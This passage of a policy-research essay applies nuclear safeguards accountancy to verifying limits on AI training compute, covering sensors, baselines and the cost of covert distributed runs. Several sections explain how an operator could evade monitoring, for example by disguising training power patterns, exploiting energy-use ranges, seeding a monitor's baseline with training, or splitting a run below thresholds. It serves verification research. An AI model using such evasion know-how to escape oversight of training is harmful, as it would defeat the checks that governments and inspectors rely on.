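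The second check's independence depends on what he does. Remeasuring the closing inventory can expose a misreading. If someone read the stock 6 kg too low, the MUF was 6 kg too high, and a correct measurement removes the excess. Without that correction, the error should appear in the following week's balance with the opposite sign. Weighing the same material again on the same scale reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

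When an excess persists, the inspector should recalibrate the instruments. If the input scale reads too high, he can correct every balance since the error began. If the scale is accurate, he has ruled out the most plausible innocent explanation for a steady loss. Recalibration is therefore the greatest threat to an operator who hides a loss behind measurement bias, though only a physical inspection can show where the material went.

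Avenhaus and colleagues add that inspectors need an estimate of the missing amount before they can discuss consequences, since a test result shows only that the figures are hard to explain by chance. The most precise unbiased estimate uses the same weights as the Neyman-Pearson test, so it depends on the pattern, which the inspector has to guess. The running total is generally less precise but doesn't require guessing the pattern.

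### The leak at THORP

A leak at a reprocessing plant shows how much time can pass between an alarm and its explanation. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in England dissolved spent fuel and separated its uranium and plutonium. On 20 April 2005, a camera inspection found 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel on the floor of a shielded cell, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). The liquid contained about 22 tonnes of fuel, including around 160 kg of plutonium, according to *culture clubbed* in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. That much plutonium is about 20 significant quantities. Nobody had diverted the plutonium, and it never left the building.

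A feed pipe to a measuring tank had cracked from metal fatigue. The leak began before 28 August 2004 and stayed small for months. In January 2005 the pipe broke off and the leak grew, according to World Nuclear News in *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. In diversion terms, this was a protracted loss that became much faster.

The accountancy figures did reveal it. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, give an account from inside the companies that ran the plant. Staff compared the uranium and plutonium expected from reactor records with the amounts measured after dissolution. The gap between the two, called the shipper-receiver difference, works much like a MUF for one stage of the process. In early 2005 it showed a growing shortfall outside its normal uncertainty band. Staff first blamed calculation errors. By late March,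 rechecks and new measurements had confirmed that the shortfall was real, and the camera inspection followed in April.

Checking the arithmetic first was reasonable, but it wasted time because the staff had other evidence that could have settled the question sooner. The level detector in the cell's sump had been reading too low for months, and repairing it was not a priority. Automatic samples from the sump showed uranium and plutonium three times, but nobody noticed these among the many routine results. Transfer records also showed more liquid leaving one tank than arriving in the next, although this would have been clear only after the leak had grown. According to Burrows and colleagues, the company's Board of Enquiry found that the operators thought a leak in such a new plant was so unlikely that any sign of one had to have another explanation.

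## Applying the tests to computing time at declared data centres

Staff at THORP found the leak because they could compare their measurements with an independent figure for what should have been there. An inspector of AI chips would have such a figure too. In a month, a registered fleet can deliver only as many chip-hours as it has chips multiplied by hours. The chips spend some of those hours idle and some on permitted work, so

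unaccounted time = chip-hours available − idle time − verified permitted work.

This is the counterpart of MUF. The table shows an invented month for a fleet of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, where one H100-month means one chip for one month:

| Item | H100-months |
|---|---|
| Available | 100,000 |
| Minus idle time and repairs | 18,000 |
| Minus verified inference (running finished models) | 61,000 |
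| Minus verified permitted training | 19,500 |
| Unaccounted for | 1,500 |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, calls this kind of comparison "compute accounting". It covers only data centres the inspectorate knows about, so undeclared sites need other methods. As with plutonium, the remainder would rarely be zero even if no computing time were diverted.

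### Measuring the entries

The first two entries are the easier ones. Inspectors can count chips, and an electricity meter on the supply to each server can show when its chips are active. Seals and cameras would make tampering visible. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so there are several ways to cross-check the count.

Permitted work is harder, because the inspector must establish both that it happened and how many chip-hours it needed. To check that it happened, he can rerun random samples on chips he trusts and compare the results. In inference, the same model can answer the same question differently depending on random choices in the software, how the operator groups requests, and the order in which a chip adds rounded numbers. Baker and colleagues propose recording the random seeds, rerunning whole groups of requests and using integer arithmetic, and they expect exact repetition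 to be feasible.

For the second part they offer three methods. The most direct is

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the programming. Suppose the inspector assumes 40%. An honest operator who manages only 36% cannot account for 10% of the hours he used. An operator who secretly achieves 44% has 9% of the credited hours to spare, and the balance still closes. The same mistake recurs every month, so it acts as a systematic error.

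Baker and colleagues propose that the inspector assume a high but achievable utilisation and help honest operators reach it. The second method estimates the number of operations from power measurements. The third counts only chip-hours whose power or data traffic matches the declared work, though an operator might imitate the expected pattern with fewer chips.

None of this is ready for use. Baker and colleagues list workload modelling, the sensors and the tamper-proof enclosures as open research problems, and expect "significant error bars" even from the best external measurements. Keeping the errors small might require a sensor on every chip, and so millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, but these would not supply numbers for a monthly balance.

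### Checking what kind of work the chips do

Several newer methods try to distinguish training from inference without measuring the exact amount of either. They could support the inference entry in the balance, which would be the largest entry for many fleets.

An interconnect limit caps how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Copies of a model have to share updates constantly during ordinary large-scale training, but hardly need to communicate when they only answer users. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two linked machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, and text inference sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, below their proposed cap of 1 megabyte a second.

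They also tried DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, which reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Sending that much would still take about 28 hours at the proposed cap. However, loading a model onto the chips exceeds the cap, and so would a busy production system. They estimate that 72 chips serving a model with 671 billion parameters need about 1.4 megabytes a second. The prototype also relied on monitoring software running on the operator's own machines.

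Even under a well-enforced cap, chip-hours could contribute to a forbidden training run. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by practising tasks, and much of the computing goes into generating its attempts. Generating them is inference, so capped machines could do it.

A current sensor can check a chip's workload without relying on the operator's software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped one to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a statistical model only to permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would cause an alarm. In continuous monitoring, the model detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

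That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a fleet of 100,000 would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. The inspector would have to combine results across chips and time to keep to a yearly limit on false alarms. Kimpson also used a small model, with 168 million parameters, and did not test the detector against an operator who adapts his methods to it.

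A power meter for a whole building would be simpler to install. Training usually alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so its power draw rises and falls regularly. In simulations, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm probability of 1%. The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each training step. This hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but with a full day of data they still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm probability of 0.1% per run.

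The hidden run in these simulations accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. A run on a tenth of a building's chips would presumably be much harder to detect, so the meters might have to cover smaller groups of machines.

### An illustrative run of 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the operator of the 100,000 H100s wants to train a forbidden model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that. A month has 2.63 million seconds, so one H100-month delivers about 1.05 × 10²¹ FLOP. The run therefore needs about 9,500 H100-months.

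Assume that the monthly balance has a standard deviation of 2% of capacity, or 2,000 H100-months, and that the errors are random, independent and normally distributed. The inspector allows a 5% false-alarm probability per year. These numbers do not come from a real fleet and serve only to compare the tests.

If the inspector tests each month separately, each test may have a false-alarm probability of 1 − 0.95^(1/12), or 0.43%. This puts the threshold at 2.63 standard deviations, about 5,300 H100-months. An operator who does the whole run in one month exceeds it by a wide margin, and the detection probability is

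Φ(9,500/2,000 − 2.63) = Φ(2.12) ≈ 98%.

If the inspector tests only the yearly total, the standard deviation grows to 2,000 × √12, or about 6,900 H100-months. The detection probability is then

Φ(9,500/6,900 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.27) ≈ 39%,

however the operator divides the run over the year.

Now let the operator spread the run evenly over twelve months. He takes about 790 H100-months each month, or 0.4 standard deviations, which gives each monthly test a 1.3% chance of an alarm. Over the year this adds up to 1 − (1 − 0.013)¹², or about 14%. The inspector can also run both tests and give each half of the 5%, which raises the monthly threshold to 2.86 standard deviations and the yearly one to 1.96:

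| How the operator takes 9,500 H100-months | Monthly tests | Yearly total | Both tests, 2.5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one month | 98% | 39% | 97% |
| Over three months | 40% | 39% | 43% |
| Over twelve months | 14% | 39% | 31% |

As with the pair of tests for plutonium, even a modest delay helps the operator a lot. Stretching the run from one month to three cuts the pair's probability of detecting it by more than half.

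These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the monthly errors are independent. If the error is entirely systematic, for example because the inspector always misjudges utilisation by the same amount, the error in the yearly total grows to 12 × 2,000, or 24,000 H100-months. A test on the yearly total then has only about an 11% chance of detecting the run.

Disguising the run could make it easier to find in the balance. In small-scale experiments, Kimpson and colleagues found that training with their best disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality. If that held for a large run, the operator would need about 18,300 to 34,900 H100-months instead of 9,500. With random errors, the yearly total alone would have an 84% chance of detecting the smaller amount and would almost certainly detect the larger.

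### Whether a 2% error is realistic

The first published error bounds are much less favourable. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined how much hidden computing an electricity meter could miss on an A100 chip. This is hard to determine because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and the chip's voltage. In their measurements, 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. An operator can run declared work at the low end of this range and use the saved energy for hidden work. The total looks normal if the inspector cannot rule out that the declared work ran at the high end.

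They limit the hidden work, as a share of the chip's peak capacity for the declared format, to the smaller of two amounts:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low)/r_hidden + b

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ.

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work occupies, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy use per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy use per hidden operation. The term b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and γ is the peak speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. More declared work lets the operator hide more energy use but leaves less chip time for hidden work.

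The worst case for the inspector is h = 0.42. If hidden 8-bit operations use 0.51 picojoules each and b = 0.26, the energy limit is 0.42 × 1.09/0.51 + 0.26, or about 1.16. The chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. The inspector therefore cannot use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity.

This bound may be too pessimistic, since no single schedule may reach all the extremes at once. In an experiment, though, Kimpson and colleagues did hide work equal to 41% of capacity without changing the total energy. Extra information lowers the upper bound:

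| What the inspector knows or assumes | Most that could be hidden |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much as the transformer calculations they measured | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was warm and in use throughout | 5.9% |

From the second row on, the inspector also has to know the chip's clock speed, which no available method can verify independently. The third row excludes operations on zeros, which use little energy but compute nothing useful. Large training runs would probably use 16-bit numbers, and if the inspector can assume that, the first two bounds fall to 66% and 23%.

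The illustrative run needs 3.8% of the fleet's peak capacity for one month. If the 5.9% bound applied to the whole fleet, an operator could complete the run in less than three weeks without exceeding it. The example assumes a much smaller monthly error of 2%, which is 0.8% of peak capacity once utilisation is included. Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s with the chips' built-in energy counters and give no figure for a fleet. Nobody else appears to have published one, so the 2% remains an assumption.

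The bounds are also not standard deviations, because random errors partly cancel over twelve months, while an operator who has found a way to hide 5% of capacity can do so every month. Even a purely random error, if it were 5% of capacity instead of 2%, would reduce the probability of detection to 27% for the one-month run under the monthly tests and 14% for the twelve-month run under the yearly total.

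### How far the comparison with plutonium holds

Computing time resembles plutonium in one important respect, which is that small diversions add up. A developer can save a model's parameters and resume training later, so each month's training adds to the last. About 790 chips running for a year can therefore do the same number of operations as 9,500 running for a month. If an interrupted run had to start again, taking a few chip-hours at a time would be pointless.

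Computing time, unlike plutonium, cannot be stored. A misread plutonium inventory shows up in the next balance because any material that nobody took is still there. A chip-hour is gone whether or not anyone uses it, so a mistake in June's balance leaves no trace in July's. To check June again, inspectors need records from sealed meters and logs that the operator could not alter. The operator, for his part, cannot save up idle hours for a later burst of training.

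The amount of computing the violator needs also shrinks over time. At the threefold yearly reduction that Scher and colleagues cite, the illustrative run would need only about 3,200 H100-months after one year. With the same instruments, the monthly tests would then have about a 19% chance of detecting a one-month run, down from 98%. Baker and colleagues doubt that inspectors could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely, and they consider external measurements most useful early on, when a small undeclared share of computing matters less.

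The Karlsruhe calculations also assume honest data and treat measurement error as a property of the instruments. At a data centre, however, the operator can influence the errors that conceal a diversion, because he chooses the number format, the clock speed and how efficiently each program runs. If the inspector estimates the standard deviation from fleets where nobody was trying to cheat, the detection formula will make detection look easier than it is.

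### Taking the baseline during a diversion

Most of these methods need a baseline, such as normal utilisation or the normal pattern of electrical current. If the operator is already training a forbidden model when the inspector records the baseline, the diversion becomes part of it, like a constant loss at the model reprocessing plant. In the illustrative fleet, a steady diversion of 790 chips would leave an unexplained gap of 0.8% every month, which the inspector might subtract as measurement bias.

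Kimpson measured how little training in the calibration recording would make the monitor miss a hidden run. His monitor sets its alarm threshold so that 5% of the five-second samples in that recording lie above it. He added 18 samples of training to the 340 samples of permitted work, which made training almost exactly 5% of the total. The threshold rose to the level of the training samples, and the monitor missed one of the hidden runs entirely. The higher threshold caused no extra alarms on permitted work, so the inspector would have had no sign of a problem. Testing the monitor on openly declared training did not reveal the problem either, because it still flagged over 99% of that training.

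An innocent omission was much easier to detect. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

The inspector could record the baseline on his own chips instead, but he would need to know how closely they match the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues found that four A100s of the same model differed in energy use by no more than 2% to 3%, and they expect larger differences between chip generations and cooling systems. If the inspector's few reference chips differed from the fleet's average by that much, the error would recur in every monthly balance until he replaced or recalibrated them.

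## Splitting or stretching a covert training run: what each choice costs

A violator who keeps his chips off the register avoids the balance of chip-hours, but he still has to decide how many sites to spread them over and how long to run them. Splitting a run among more sites and stretching it over a longer time both make it harder to notice. Splitting makes each site smaller without reducing the number of chips, while stretching reduces the number he has to buy. Only stretching corresponds to protracted diversion, and splitting is more like stealing from many stores at once.

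The amount of computing ties the two choices together:

FLOP = number of sites × peak speed of each site × utilisation × running time.

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed, an undeclared site could have at most 16 H100-equivalents. At half their peak speed, sites of that size could complete the earlier illustrative run of 10²⁵ FLOP in any of these ways:

| Running time | Sites needed |
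|---|---|
| 1 month | 480 |
| 4.5 months | 107 |
| 1 year | 40 |
| 2 years | 20 |
| 40 years | 1 |

These figures assume that scattered chips work together as well as chips in one building. In practice, scattered chips lose some efficiency, and with ordinary training methods they could hardly work together.

### Training over slow connections

In ordinary large-scale training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train on different parts of the data. After every step, they exchange and average their updates so the copies stay identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that one exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about 8 days over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits a second. A full training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

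DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each group take many steps on its own before the groups compare results. After H steps, they calculate

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θₘ),

where M is the number of groups, θ_start is the set of parameters with which they all began the round, and θₘ is what group m has after its H steps. The average change, Δ, then guides one larger update to the shared model. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, it helps a great deal if this update has momentum, meaning that it partly continues in the direction of earlier updates. Simply averaging the copies gives a worse model. The groups exchange only 1/H as much data as before, and the original experiments went up to H = 500 with a small loss of quality.

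Compression reduces the traffic further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a method called SparseLoCo, in which each group sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers. Each number sent takes 14 bits, 2 for its rounded value and 12 for its position. The group therefore sends an average of 14 bits for every 64 numbers, which would take 2,048 bits uncompressed at 32 bits each, so it sends 146 times less data. It saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next round. Because the groups also took 30 steps between exchanges, they sent over 4,000 times less data than if they had exchanged everything after every step.

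The first versions of DiLoCo still made all groups wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo removes the wait. Once enough groups are ready, a central program collects pieces of the model from them and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If a group breaks down, the others carry on and it can rejoin later.

Another approach splits the model itself, so that each participant holds only a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Participants need much less memory but have to communicate during every training step. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) made this workable over the internet by compressing the intermediate results about a hundredfold.

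### What the methods have achieved by late 2026

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues released in March 2026, is the largest documented run of this kind by amount of computing. Training its 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for new models. Anyone with the necessary chips could join or leave. The run had about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Based on the speed Rahman lists for a closely related chip, eight B200s are about 18 H100-equivalents, so each participant would have slightly exceeded the proposed limit for an undeclared site.

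Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much data, scored 65.6% on MMLU and 84.3% on HellaSwag. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of slow connections. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023. Clark writes that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now.

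Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation over the same kind of link. In separate experiments, the method reached an average benchmark accuracy of 64.1%, against 64.4% for conventional training. In simulations with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits a second. With 2.4 million simulated chips and frequent breakdowns, eight independent groups spent 80% of the time on useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that had to adjust after every failure. The team physically used only thousands of chips. Google's sites were large data centres, so the experiment provides little evidence about training across hundreds of tiny ones.

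The newest large public run is Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues described in July 2026. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 system, and the model was nearly as good as a centrally trained one. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula, one-eighteenth as much as Covenant-72B.

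Some other projects have larger models but did far less training. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a model with 100 billion parameters split across 48 chips in five data centres, which trained for about two days before the developers stopped it to save money. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 and calls it the largest decentralised model on record. The release does not say how much data the model saw, and without that figure nobody can tell how much computing the run took. Orion-100B shows how misleading a parameter count can be:

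| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |

Orion-100B is the largest model in the table and used about 700 times less computing than Covenant-72B.

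### What splitting costs

Rahman built a simulator to estimate what a determined developer could do with sites just under the proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents, ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second and about two years. These are the cheapest configurations he found for several amounts of computing:

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Efficiency | Conventional run of equal quality (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
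|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 42% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $2.3 billion |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The costs include chips, servers and networking equipment but not electricity, premises or staff. The target is useful computing after efficiency losses, so the chips perform more operations than the first column shows. The 34 sites would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to achieve the equivalent of 10²⁵ useful ones.

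Efficiency in the simulator is the product of several factors. Taking many steps between exchanges lowers it by 2% to 10%, and compressing the updates lowers it by about 1%. In most configurations, by far the largest loss comes from averaging many copies that have trained on different data. Rahman compares this to two hikers descending parallel valleys, whose average position may be on the hill between them. The loss is about 10% with few copies but can reach 85% with hundreds. In the last two rows, groups of sites share one copy of the model, which raises efficiency again, but compressing the intermediate results adds a loss.

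A small site also has too little memory for a very large model, so the violator trains a smaller one on far more data than would be ideal. The fourth column gives Rahman's estimate of how much conventional, well-proportioned training would produce a model of the same quality. For the 10²⁶ run, this is 2.1 × 10²⁵, about the same amount of computing as he lists for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The violator would spend $3.8 billion and cross the highest threshold in any of these laws or proposals, but the model would be much weaker than one trained conventionally with the same amount of computing.

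Rahman considers this measure too pessimistic for moderate amounts of extra data, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use. His objection is fair for the first row, where the violator uses 1.3 times the ideal amount of data, but it hardly applies to the last, where the violator uses 51 times that amount. His conclusion that distributed training can match current frontier models is therefore hard to reconcile with his table.

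Costs rise much faster than compute. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP multiplies the cost by 19, and going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ multiplies it by more than 120. Rahman estimates that at 10²⁵ FLOP, a distributed run costs about three times as much as a conventional one.

The larger estimates are also less reliable. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and he acknowledges extrapolating by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. The run in the first row needs two copies and roughly twice the computing of Covenant-72B, so it is close to what people have already done. The second needs about 20 times the computing of Covenant-72B and somewhat more copies. Nobody has tried anything like the last three. For configurations that share a model among sites, a more cautious assumption about compression halves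 the estimated quality-adjusted computing at 2,000 sites.

The extrapolation may err in either direction. Epoch AI, using one of the same underlying experiments, estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, 34 copies would have an efficiency of about 50%, better than Rahman's 37%. On the other hand, he assumes that the violator has enough good training data. The 180-billion-parameter model in his last row would need over 90 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, about six times as many as Llama 3.1-405B used and more than anyone has collected from the open web. Repeating data would help less with each pass.

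Rahman also says that his configurations would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even if the run lasted only six months. This is true of the larger configurations against the proposed 10²⁴ limit, but not of the cheapest configuration for each threshold. Two sites that perform 1.3 × 10²⁴ useful operations in two years perform only about 3.2 × 10²³ in six months. Interpolating between his efficiency figures suggests that a violator would need about nine sites, costing roughly $8 million, to reach 10²⁴ in six months. Finishing in a quarter of the time thus costs about five times as much, because adding sites makes every site less efficient.

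### How long a run can usefully last

If stretching a run saves so much hardware, why not take ten years? The reason is that chips and training methods improve. A developer who waits can buy better chips, use better methods and perhaps raise more money, and at some point he overtakes a rival who started earlier. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense:

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I),

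where g_H is the yearly growth rate of computing per dollar, g_S that of software efficiency and g_I that of spending.

The formula follows from a trade-off between training for longer and starting later with better resources. Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and settles on his chips, methods and budget when he starts. Starting T years before the date gives him T years of computing, but each year yields only e^(−gT) times as much useful computing as it would with the resources available at that date, where g is the sum of the three rates. Total useful computing is therefore proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g.

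The rates in the formula are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Rahman gives these values for the present and for a world under the agreement:

| | Present growth per year | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.37 times | 1.06 times |
| Software efficiency | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Spending on training | 3.5 times | 1.03 times |
| Sum of the logarithms | 2.67 | 0.49 |
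| Longest useful run | 4.5 months | 740 days |

An agreement that succeeds in slowing AI progress therefore makes the slow option more attractive, because a model that takes two years to train will still be worth having, whereas fast progress would have made it obsolete. Before efficiency losses, a 740-day run needs less than a fifth as many chips as a 4.5-month run.

The agreement's restrictions on research matter most here, since software accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining growth. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress altogether. Rahman thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic, and his figures for it come from correspondence with them. If software improved by only 10% a year instead of 50%, the longest useful run would last about five and a half years, and with no progress of any kind there would be no limit on its length.

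T is not a deadline, however. It marks the peak of a fairly flat curve, and a violator can stop well short of it without losing much. The next table, calculated from the same formula, shows how much useful computing a run of each length delivers by the fixed date, as a share of the best possible:

| Length of run | Present growth | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 48% | 11% |
| 4.5 months | 100% | 42% |
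| 1 year | 50% | 82% |
| 2 years | 7% | 100% |
| 4 years | under 1% | 75% |

Under the agreement, a violator who halves his run from two years to one gives up only 18% of the useful computing. A longer run also gives inspectors and informants more time to find him, so he would probably choose a run closer to one year than two.

Long covert runs are somewhat more attractive than the formula implies, for two reasons. First, a violator with a fixed budget gains nothing from the growth of spending elsewhere. Without the spending-growth term, the longest useful run is about eight and a half months at present and 787 days under the agreement. Second, he may not have to commit to one set of chips, because low-communication training lets him add newer ones during the run. Decoupled DiLoCo mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run with no loss of quality.

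Slower progress would give the violator more time for the run, but it would also help the inspectorate because the run would need more computing than under faster progress. Over two years, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability would fall by a factor of 2.25 instead of about nine.

### Whether splitting undermines limits on computing

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that policy discussions often confuse distributed with decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites, whereas decentralised training pools chips from many independent contributors with nobody in charge. Large companies already train across several data centres because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Decentralised projects aim to produce models that no company controls. Both kinds of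 training rely on the same low-communication methods. Even Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are not fully decentralised by this definition, because Covenant used a central validator to select contributions and Agora has a single gatekeeper that admits new machines.

A covert run by a state or company would be distributed but controlled by one party. The violator wouldn't have to attract volunteers or guard against strangers who submit false results, which are two of the hardest problems for public projects, but it would have to pay for every chip. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run into parts that each stay below a regulatory threshold. They think low-communication methods make this much more feasible, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They also say these methods change how developers can use chips without reducing how many they need, so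 they expect export controls on chips to remain useful.

Epoch AI mainly asks how far decentralised training can grow. It found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, but were still about 1,000 times smaller than the frontier at the end of 2025. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they can keep growing that fast for so long, because contributors would have to supply enormous numbers of chips. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The machines that secure Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, enough to buy AI chips for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From such comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but probably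 won't reach the frontier this decade.

None of this contradicts Rahman's main claim. Epoch AI also considers large training runs over the internet technically feasible. It doubts whether loose networks of contributors can gather enough chips, but a government with a few billion dollars would not have that problem. It also agrees with part of his conclusion, since it expects decentralised projects to limit which models governments can regulate by watching large data centres.

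*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, a 2025 article on the news site Transformer, is more reassuring. It quotes Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing, argued that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier run, however many buildings they use, so governments can keep track of them. According to the article, secret sites would still be too big to hide and would need conspicuous new fibre-optic cables between them.

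The argument about cables has not held up well. Covenant-72B used ordinary internet connections, and Google's run across four regions used no more bandwidth than existing links between data centres can provide. The argument may still hold for frontier runs, which nobody has tried this way. The argument about ownership depends on the size of the run. Rahman's configuration for 10²⁴ FLOP needs 32 H100s, which a university department might own. His configuration for 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 75,000, or half a percent of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's late-2025 estimate, and few organisations could buy that many without attracting attention.

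Transformer also expected reinforcement learning to make monitoring harder, because it requires less communication between chips. The largest decentralised run of this kind that Epoch AI found was INTELLECT-2, which used over 800 machines to generate practice attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. A violator would still need a capable model to start from, but could copy or download one instead of training it.

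Some of these disagreements are factual, and larger experiments could settle them. The most important is over how much efficiency a run loses with hundreds of copies, since the costs in the lower half of Rahman's table depend on it. Another is over how fast public projects will grow. In April 2025, Import AI (2025) predicted a distributed run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by the end of the year. Covenant-72B was already in training by then, and its developers published the finished model three months later.

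The larger disagreement is about which runs matter. Transformer and Epoch AI compare distributed training with the frontier and find it far behind. Rahman compares it with legal and proposed thresholds, the lowest of which, 10²⁴ FLOP, it could easily reach. Covenant-72B used about half that much compute, and its quality suggests that a model just above the threshold would not be remarkable today. Better training methods would raise what such a run can achieve, though more slowly under the agreement. At the rate of improvement Rahman assumes under the agreement, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years would achieve as much as one of 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP does now.

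## Choosing checks that cover both a fast and a slow covert run

An inspector who does not know that a site exists has no balance to test. He learns of it through an event such as an employee's report, a purchase record that doesn't add up, the discovery of unregistered chips, or a satellite photograph of unusual cooling equipment. Any of these could happen in the first month or never. The violator's pace still matters because it changes how many such events he risks.

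Rahman describes two opposing pressures on a violator's choice of pace. A longer operation gives informants and investigators more time to expose it, but a faster one needs more hardware for the same amount of computing, and therefore more sites and money, which makes it more visible. He expects that some violators, including those training the most capable models, would still choose long runs of up to about two years. He does not quantify either pressure, but a simple model shows how they might balance.

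### A model of discovery

Suppose the violator runs N sites for T months, and the run needs a fixed number of site-months, K = N × T. The expected number of discoveries is

aN + bT + cNT.

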